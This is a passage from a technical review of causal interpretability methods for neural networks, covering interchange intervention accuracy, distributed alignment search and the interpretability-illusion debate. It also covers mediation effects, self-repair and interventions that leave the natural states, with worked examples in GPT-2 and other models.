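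Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish rival explanations in a large network. A high IIA is therefore most convincing when the researcher names the rival algorithms and tests a case where their predictions differ, as Feucht and colleagues did when they patched internal states from calendar questions into addition problems.

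Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that reliably lets them do so. In the last addition example, S and T both correctly predict the effects of their own patches. But a high score for S isn't evidence against T, so it doesn't show that the network computes S *rather than* T.

### Where an explanation fails

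An algorithm with an IIA of 80% could fail at random or could fail on every input of one kind. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to tell these cases apart:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and find an alignment with DAS or another standard method.
2. Draw a graph with one point per input. Connect two inputs if patching between them gives the predicted output in both directions.
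3. Search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first tried it on GPT-2 small, after training it to compute (a AND b) OR c, with a, b and c each true half the time. They deliberately started with the crude hypothesis that a certain site in the middle of the network holds the final answer. This hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78. In the group of inputs that it explained well, a AND b was nearly always false, so the answer was just the value of c.

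This suggests that the site holds only c. If so, patching it gives the wrong prediction only when c is false in the source and a AND b differs between the two inputs. This happens for 3/16 of pairs, which would give an IIA of 81%, close to the measured value. Li and colleagues then added a AND b as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the full formula. The procedure also favoured this formula over (a OR c) AND (b OR c), which gives the same answer on every input.

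The method also works on a pretrained model. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. On new inputs, a rule based on position alone selected a group with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%. Testing on new inputs matters because the method builds its groups from the successful patches, which partly explains a high score on the original inputs.

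A high score within a group can also be trivial. Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a patch that did nothing would also score high. The Gemma result is more informative because its well-explained group contains four different positions.

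### How precise the score is

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number from a sample of patched runs. Asiaee treats it as an estimate of an average over two distributions that the researcher must state, one of inputs and one of interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points.

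The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. A *confidence sequence* fixes this by giving an interval after every run. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true average. The simplest version divides δ among the possible stopping times, which widens the margin after 1,000 runs to 9.5 points.

A better version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next scores will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every m whose gambler has reached 20. When scores vary little, it excludes wrong values after fewer samples. In one test by Asiaee on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the betting method needed 64 samples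 to show that a simplified version of the network matched the original at least 90% of the time under the chosen interventions, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

Researchers often want to concentrate on interventions that have already exposed failures, which would bias a plain average. Asiaee draws some interventions from the stated distribution and some from one that focuses on suspected failures, then weights each result by

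t / ((1 − α)t + αf)

where t and f are the intervention's probabilities under the stated and the focused distribution, and α is the share drawn from the focused one. With α = 0.3, an intervention with t = 1% and f = 50% gets a weight of only 0.06. No weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no single result can dominate the average. Focused sampling is better for finding failures than for confirming a high score. In the same digit test, it needed 131 samples instead of 64.

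The choice of interventions can matter far more than the width of the interval. The simplified digit network matched the original 99.0% of the time when each of its units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also stresses that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. A narrow interval around 99% can't show whether the network or the alignment map accounts for the high score.

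## Copied directions that act through an unused pathway

A patch along a single direction can give the right output for the wrong reason, even though a single direction is far more restricted than the flexible maps that can fit any algorithm. Makelov and colleagues showed that the direction can pick up the concept from one part of the state and affect the output through another part, which the network normally leaves unused. They called this an "interpretability illusion". Several of the researchers who developed DAS disputed both the name and much of the evidence.

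### A signal from one direction and an effect from another

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if two things are true. The base and source states must have different projections on v, and moving the state along v must make a difference to the later layers. A direction with both properties seems to encode the concept. But v can get each property from a different place:

v = (u + z)/√2

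The directions u and z are perpendicular unit vectors. The direction u is *causally disconnected*, meaning that changes along it never affect the output, although natural states vary along it with the concept. The direction z is *dormant*, meaning that natural states all have nearly the same projection on it, but a large enough move along it would change the output. Patching along z therefore has almost no effect.

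Let Δ = h_source − h_base. Because z·Δ is close to zero, the patch along v adds

(v·Δ)v = ½(u·Δ)(u + z)

The later layers don't use the u part, so only ½(u·Δ)z has an effect. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs along u and adds half of it along z, which the later layers do use. Patching along either direction alone would have no effect.

If v = u cos α + z sin α, the patch moves the state along z by (u·Δ) cos α sin α. This is largest at α = 45°, where v is an equal mixture of u and z. A search that rewards larger changes in the output, such as DAS, therefore tends towards such mixtures where they exist.

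Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a two-dimensional example. Switching inputs changes the state by (1, 0), and the output depends only on the state's second coordinate. Copying the whole state has no effect, but copying only its projection on (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by ½.

### Two patches that both give 5

The three-unit network has state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output 2·h₂ + h₃. Unit h₁ is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and h₂ is dormant because it is 0 for every x. The table shows the results of patching from x = 5 into x = 1.

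| Part of the state copied | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Projection on (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying the mixed direction gives the source's output for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%, the same as for h₃. But copying h₁ and h₂ in full has no effect, even though this copies the mixed direction along with everything else in h₁ and h₂.

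In (1, 0, 5), each unit has a value that some input gives it, whereas in (3, 2, 1) the whole effect comes from h₂ = 2, a value that no input produces. This makes the route through h₂ a hidden pathway, the broader subject of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Both states lie off the line of natural states, so that alone does not separate the two cases. Nor does distance from the line, since (3, 2, 1) is closer to it (2.45) than (1, 0, 5) is (2.83).

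Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in a network this simple, because rotating the coordinates can give the "illusory" direction the role that h₃ played before. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the neurons of an MLP block with the residual stream, and that the mixture would be a poor unit of explanation because heads and MLP blocks seem to do different jobs. Their argument therefore depends on treating these components as meaningful units.

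### Which name to avoid

Their main experiment uses the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal into the residual stream at the last word. The signal mostly encodes position, and here it means "avoid the second name". Other heads in layers 9 to 11, the *name movers*, use it to select which name to attend to and copy.

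If the source sentence begins "Then, John and Mary" instead, the answer is still Mary, but the signal becomes "avoid the first name". Copying only this signal into the original sentence should make the model avoid Mary and answer John.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the signal at the last word. They tried two sites between the heads that write the signal and those that read it: the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block and the residual stream after layer 8. Earlier work had found that that MLP block contributes little to this task. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places.

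They then split each direction into two orthogonal parts, one in the null space of the next computation and one in its *row space*. For the MLP block, the next computation is the output matrix W_out. For the residual stream, every direction is read by at least one later head, so they used the query matrices of three name mover heads, which together read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

| Part of the state copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
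|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The logit difference here is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A fall of 100% makes the two names equally likely on average, and a negative fall means the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name.

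The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although copying the block's entire state increased it by 8%. The null-space part of the direction has no effect alone, but removing it eliminated most of the direction's effect. The other evidence also fits the algebra. The null-space and row-space parts had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), and the two name orders differed much more along the null-space part. In the direction that the name movers respond to, the block's output barely distinguished the two orders on ordinary runs but distinguished them strongly after the patch.

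A single direction may capture the signal badly if the block represents it in many dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues patched 100 directions, the fall was 62%. They then split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. This copies everything the 100-direction patch copied and more, but the fall was only 17%, much as copying h₁ and h₂ together does nothing in the three-unit network. In the residual stream, the same step changed the fall only from 190% to 200%.

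The residual direction is the paper's example of a success. About 91% of its length lies in the row space, compared with 50% for a random vector, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Among the earlier components, only the heads known to produce the signal write different values along the residual direction for the two name orders. The site is also a bottleneck, because everything earlier layers contribute at the last word passes through the residual stream there, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP block.

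### Why random weights work too

To check whether the MLP block had learned anything relevant, Makelov and colleagues replaced its weights with random ones, scaled to give outputs of the same size. They kept the real block's output in the run and added only the change that a patch produced in the random block. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the original one. Since the random weights held no learned information about names, the effect must come from the block's place in the network, between the heads that write the signal and those that read it.

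They explain this in two steps. First, a signal in the residual stream also reaches the neurons of any MLP block that reads the stream, and it mostly survives there, even in the null space of W_out (the activation directions that W_out maps to zero). In one test, they shifted residual states by a tenth of their typical length, forwards or backwards along a random direction. A simple classifier could tell which way from the neuron activations 99.6% of the time. Second, W_out has full rank, so for any direction in the stream, including the one the name movers read, some pattern of neuron activations will write to it. Adding that pattern to a null-space direction that carries the signal gives a direction that works when patched.

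By this argument, every MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream probably contains such a direction. Makelov and colleagues doubt that all these blocks take part in the task, because most circuits found so far use only a small share of a network's components.

### Editing a fact in one layer

In the second experiment, Makelov and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained one direction in the MLP neurons at the last word of the subject, for each of 40 pairs of facts and a range of layers, so that patching would change one answer to the other. The patches often succeeded, but the effect nearly vanished when they copied only the direction's row-space part or the entire MLP state.

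This result has a close link to *rank-one editing*, which changes a fact permanently. The best-known method, ROME (2022), adds a matrix abᵀ to W_out, where a and b are vectors. The edit adds (b·h)a to the block's output for any state h, while a patch along v adds (v·Δ)W_out v. To make the edit reproduce the patch at the patched word, we can therefore choose

a = (v·Δ)W_out v  and any b with b·h_base = 1

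In the three-unit network, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output from 1 to 5. With a = 4 and b = (1, 0, 0), the equivalent edit changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), so the input 1 now gives 5. The edit connects h₁, which already varied with the input, to the output. The original network did not store the fact that 1 should give 5. The edit also makes the input 5 give 25. ROME chooses b to keep such side effects small on typical states.

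Conversely, Makelov and colleagues approximated real ROME edits with an intervention that removes the state's projection on a direction of adjustable length. The intervention was very similar to the edits in layers 20 to 35. Without the direction's null-space part, the intervention hardly raised the new answer's probability.

This would explain why editing can work in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Using a dormant pathway isn't a defect in an edit, since its purpose is to change the network. But a successful edit in a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

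### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that the null-space test would also rule out directions that everyone accepts. They apply it to h₃, the intended direction (0, 0, 1) in the three-unit network. The null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1) is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 2)/√5. (They print √3 instead of √5, but this doesn't affect the result.) The intended direction splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only the row-space part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this measure, 80% of the intended direction's effect depends on the null space.

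The figure of 1.8 comes from using the row-space part at its own length, about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which changes the patched state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make it larger. But the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test with rescaling, and without it gives 2.6, so it fails less badly than h₃ does. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions here, because the network outputs a single number, so the row space has only one dimension and the row-space parts of both directions point the same way. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the row space of W_out has 768 dimensions.

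Wu and colleagues also point out that natural variation need not avoid null spaces. When the input to the three-unit network goes from 1 to 5, the state changes by (4, 0, 4), and 90% of the squared length of that change lies in the null space. There is no particular reason for the states of real networks to avoid directions that the next computation ignores. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that directions like the one in the MLP block will be common, but they regard this as a fact about the geometry of representations. They would call a well-supported case "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a direction merely for having a large null-space part, but it doesn't explain the result with random weights or why copying the whole MLP state has no effect.

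Wu and colleagues' third objection is that the patches in the MLP block mostly failed. IIA there was between 0% and 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets about 91% of these sentences right. When they repeated the experiment, they found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, and concluded that the block has hardly any information about name position. A researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the model's answer. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

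That example describes a near tie, but GPT-2 is usually far from one on this task. The average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several heads share the signal, so patching one component may not change the answer even if that component matters. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they ran DAS on each layer 8 head alone, IIA was 0% for all of them, including the two that earlier work had identified as sources of the signal. A component with an IIA near zero may therefore be idle or may contribute part of the signal.

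The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This tests only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and a direction can pass by fitting two particular states. Wu and colleagues would not accept such a direction as an alignment, so the experiment provides little evidence about what DAS finds when researchers train and test it properly. The objection doesn't affect the algebra connecting patches to edits, or the experiment on names, which tested directions on new names and sentences.

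The disagreement narrowed somewhat in print. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the version that Makelov and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2024. In its abstract, they attribute the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions".

### What would decide a particular case

The two groups agree that in GPT-2 the signal is in the residual stream after layer 8 and the MLP block contributes little. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can work on new inputs through a route that ordinary runs don't use, but Wu and colleagues show that a null-space part is not enough to identify such a patch. Deciding whether a new patch works this way takes evidence about its route as well as its effect on the output.

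An obvious first check is to copy the whole state at the same site and compare the effects. The MLP direction looks suspect on this check because the whole state has no comparable effect. But Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the check would miss the disputed direction in the three-unit network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that the comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces, but doesn't settle whether to call the rest an illusion or latent causal structure.

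A more direct check is whether the normal route changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give an example where the source state is (2, 0, 1), the base state is (0, 0, 0) and the output is the sum of the last two numbers. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (1, 1, 0), which changes the output from 0 to 1, matching the source's output. But the third number, which normally carries the difference, is still 0. For claims about mechanisms, they recommend testing the natural pathway and the effects of the separate components. In a real network, this means finding which components write to the direction on ordinary runs and which later ones read it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the residual direction.

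Researchers can also choose directions without optimizing for their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that share as little information with each other as possible, and patches them in the residual stream. In the three-unit network, this approach would reject (1, 1, 0)/√2 because x can also be read from the rest of the state. It would also reject h₃, because h₁ always has the same value. It would accept (1, 0, 1)/√2, which moves h₁ and h₃ together. Patching along that direction gives (5, 0, 5), a natural state with the right output, but researchers cannot tell from this patch which of the two units the output depends on.

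## How much of an effect belongs to the network

The name experiment in GPT-2 showed that copying one learned direction can change the output more than copying the whole state that contains it. To judge how much of a learned effect the network itself produces, we need a reference that involves no learning, and mediation analysis provides several.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a network's output is the product of two internal values, a and b. The base input gives a = 1 and b = 1, and the source input gives a = 3 and b = 2.

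- The *total effect* is the change in the output when the whole input switches from base to source: 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.
- The *indirect effect* through a is the change when only a takes its source value: 3 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 2. Activation patching measures this.
- The *direct effect* is the change when the input switches but a keeps its base value: 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1. It covers everything that bypasses a.

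The indirect and direct effects add up to 3, which is 2 less than the total effect of 5. The difference is an *interaction*, meaning that raising a has more effect when b is larger.

### Complete and partial cuts

At some sites, the indirect effect equals the total effect exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a *complete cut*. One kind consists of the states at all positions of one layer, if the two inputs have the same length. The other is the *readout*, the last state before the final normalization and conversion to logits. The rest of the computation depends on the input only through these states, so setting them all to their source values reproduces the source run's output.

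Patching a single position is only a *partial cut*, because later layers also use the other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and on a version with "vile" and "hated" instead. Patching either changed word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. The effect of a partial cut can also exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and the verb together at layer 15 produced 121.7% of the total effect, so a mixture of the two runs favoured the source's answer more than the source run did.

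### Interactions with the rest of the network

Restoring and damaging a component can have effects of different sizes, as with the AND and OR gates. In the product example, restoring a in the base run raises the output by 2, but damaging a in the source run lowers it from 6 to 2, a change of 4. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the damaging effect is always the restoring effect plus the interaction, and that

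interaction = δ_M · H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the example, the interaction is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The interaction is therefore small when the two inputs produce similar states or when the later layers are nearly linear between those states.

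Their measurements fit this. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word, damaging and restoring ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification (IOI), the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it repeated no name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with no repeated name was 0.15.

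Researchers would have missed part of the circuit in GPT-2 small if they had only restored heads or only damaged them. Restoring the strongest name mover head raised the logit difference by 2.6, while damaging it lowered the difference by only 0.3. For the heads that detect the repeated name, damage had a clear effect and restoration had almost none.

Interactions between groups can be just as large. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models compiled from programs, but in 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was essentially zero.

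### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later components may seem to compensate by changing in a way that restores part of the output, which is called *self-repair*. Research on self-repair uses "direct effect" and "total effect" for a change to a component instead of a change to the input. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the logits with every later component frozen, and the total effect is the change when those components can change too.

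*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect of an ablation was usually smaller than the direct effect in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also break later components. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks, which normally push down the most likely token, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that dropout caused similar backup heads in GPT-2 small, but the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout.

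Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes more than made up for the removed head. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. They doubted that self-repair has one explanation.

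Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. In four models judging whether statements are true, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) to the value they take on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict:

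contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and it was negative for 52 of those. A line fitted to a direction's contribution at three values of λ predicted its contribution at two others with a median error of 9% of the direction's range. A direction with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in an ordinary run and 0.5 once the signal is gone (λ = 0). It responds to the signal in the same way throughout, although it looks like a backup that switches on after damage. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

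Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers also oppose each other in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly cancelled the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and removing that output could make the next layer add back some of the missing vector.

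I think this makes standing opposition the most plausible explanation for much of self-repair, but not all of it. Ahmad and colleagues tested averages on two narrow tasks, which leaves the variation between tokens in ordinary text unexplained. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that backup heads in Pythia-410M contributed more when the heads they back up were fully ablated, but not when only those heads' direct input to them was removed. The backup heads' response must therefore also depend on other routes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such backups by ranking components on how much their ablation effect grows once the main components are ablated.

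### Why a part can exceed the whole

Interactions and self-repair involve several components. A learned direction raises a different problem because it is part of a single state. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the direction's effect can exceed that of the whole state, even in a perfectly linear network.

Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let w be the gradient of the output measure. To first order, patching the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

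e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ. Their moves add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = w·Δ

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, pull the output back.

To find the largest possible effect, let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from Δ. Then

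e(d) = |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ| (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

This is largest at φ = θ/2, halfway between the two, where it equals

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

In the three-unit network, the output is 2·h₂ + h₃, so its weights are w = (0, 2, 1). Patching the whole state from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the state by Δ = (4, 0, 4) and raises the output by 4. Since |w||Δ| = √5 × √32 ≈ 12.6, the largest effect from patching along a single direction is (4 + 12.6)/2 ≈ 8.3. That direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3.00, 2.53, 4.27) and the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source's output is 5.

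The rest of Δ is (2.00, −2.53, 0.73), which lowers the output by 4.3. No input changes h₂, but the patch raises it by 2.53, and the rest of Δ only undoes that. So the lower output doesn't mean that the network contains a mechanism that opposes the answer.

When w·Δ is positive, the effect of the best single direction is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. This factor is 2.1 here and grows as θ approaches a right angle. If one direction must work for many pairs of inputs, the result still holds as long as the pairs share nearly the same w, as they do at the readout when a task has only two answers. With many answers, a single direction may have a smaller effect than the whole state. For example, suppose that w and Δ both equal (1, 0) for one pair and (0, 1) for another. The whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction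 has an average effect greater than ½.

### What the training objective selects

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer even after the effect exceeds that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore expected DAS trained this way to end up near the best direction, and expected training with a fixed target to stop at that target. They tested this at the readout, where the total effect T is an exact reference. On the film reviews, single directions from DAS had effects between 2.0 and 4.8 times T in six models of up to a billion parameters.

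They then compared objectives in fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks each. Every objective started from the same random directions.

| Training objective | Typical effect at the readout |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 T |
| Squared distance from T | within about 3% of T |
| Match the source run's predicted distribution | 0.91–1.06 T |

In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction could exceed T, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096. In nearly all of the other 28, the base answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability below 1%. Making such an unlikely word even less likely reduces the cross-entropy loss by almost nothing, so DAS stops short of the maximum.

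The geometry also predicted the size of the excess. On tasks with two answers, the median θ was 79.7°, which allows an effect of about 3.3 T. Excluding Gemma-2-9B, the angle measured before training typically predicted the largest effect to within 2–6%.

Another possible explanation is that the inputs also differ in a second feature that shifts the output in the opposite direction, and DAS isolates the right feature. In some of the agreement tasks, for example, changing the subject from "minister" to "senators" changed both the noun and its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. The excess also remained on new inputs, since a direction can overshoot on them as consistently as on old ones.

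### Effects where the whole state has none

Most sites inside the network are partial cuts, which carry only part of the input's effect on the output, so the effect of an intervention there is compared with the measured effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks in the six small models, covering each region of the sentence at every second layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For instance, at the verb in layer 10 of the film review, patching the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T.

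A site may matter only in combination with another, so they also measured how much each site added when they patched it together with one other region of the same layer, and used the larger figure. Even so, at 4,300 sites DAS had a significant positive effect and whole-state patching did not. The DAS effects at these sites were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T.

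Much of the excess comes from changes in later attention patterns. A later head may attend little to the patched position in both the base and the source run. But a learned direction can include a component that the head reads, even if the input never varies along that component, and patching along the direction can then draw the head's attention to the position. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention patterns at their base values, the effect at the verb fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across the 4,300 sites, freezing removed 75% of the total learned effect.

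Using T as the training target doesn't solve the problem here, because a single site normally produces only part of T. Training with a squared-error loss toward T produced effects larger than the whole state's effect at most sites. Using each site's own whole-state effect as the target instead, with the same loss, produced effects close to that target.

### CausalGym and a reporting check

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change a model's answer on 29 grammatical tasks, and DAS came first. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by the benchmark's scores for whole-state patching. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size, while the ratios for the other methods rarely exceeded 1.

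They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the tasks. Correcting this raised the score of the simplest method, which uses the difference between the average states of two classes, from 58–78% to 96–98% of the whole-state score. DAS still led, at about 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score. But when they rebuilt the benchmark's maps, almost all of that lead came from effects beyond what the whole state produced at the same sites. The lead is therefore poor evidence that DAS finds the relevant variable more accurately.

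The benchmark's account of where information travels was better supported. In one task, the word "No" at the start of a sentence makes "any" a likely continuation. Arora and colleagues had used DAS to trace this information from word to word through Pythia-1B, and the whole-state effects followed the same path. But DAS also produced effects of 1.1–1.4 T at "No" itself in layers 6 to 8, where the whole-state effects were at most 0.06 T.

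Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, alone and in combination with another region. At a complete cut, use the total effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and don't treat an excess as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole state has no clear positive effect, don't conclude from the learned effect that the network uses the site.

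They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and needs no gradients. It is more sensitive than comparing interchange intervention accuracy, which can't show an excess when whole-state patching gets every answer right.

### What a first-order result leaves out

Treating the parts as additive ignores curvature, which also produces interactions between them. In the product example, the state is (a, b), so Δ = (2, 1). Patching a alone gives 2, patching b alone gives 1, and patching both gives 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient at the midpoint between the two states, (2, 1.5), which gives w = (1.5, 2). This approximation gives the correct total of 5, but it assigns 3 to a and 2 to b because it splits the interaction of 2 equally between them.

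Little computation remains at the readout, and the errors there are small. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits with a curved function. The measured maximum exceeded the predicted one in 47 of its 71 tasks, but in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit. Inside the networks, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The theory explains why an excess can occur there but doesn't limit how large it can be. It also assumes perpendicular parts, so it doesn't cover the overlapping directions of a sparse autoencoder.

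The comparison with whole-state patching uses measured effects, so it doesn't rely on the approximation, but it captures only the net effect of the whole state. If a state carries two signals that cancel, or if later components compensate for the patch, the net effect can be near zero even though the state contains the variable. A learned direction might then isolate one of the signals. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. That answers how much the network transmits through the site, but the direction could still help a researcher learn which variables the state encodes.

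## When interventions leave the natural states, and when that matters

Most interventions other than whole-state patching build a new vector by mixing two states, adding a fixed vector or approximating a state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues use the term *divergence* for cases where these vectors fall outside the natural states. They asked how often this happens and when it undermines the researcher's conclusion.

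### Swapping one coordinate

Suppose the natural states at a site fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The new state is outside the disc. Each of its coordinates occurs in some natural state, but no natural state has both. Most swaps are less extreme. If we draw two states uniformly at random from the disc, the swapped state falls outside it in about 9.5% of cases (½ − 4/π²).

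Grant and colleagues prove which sets avoid the problem completely. Call a set M *closed* under swaps if copying any selection of coordinates from one member into another always gives a member. This holds exactly when

M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d

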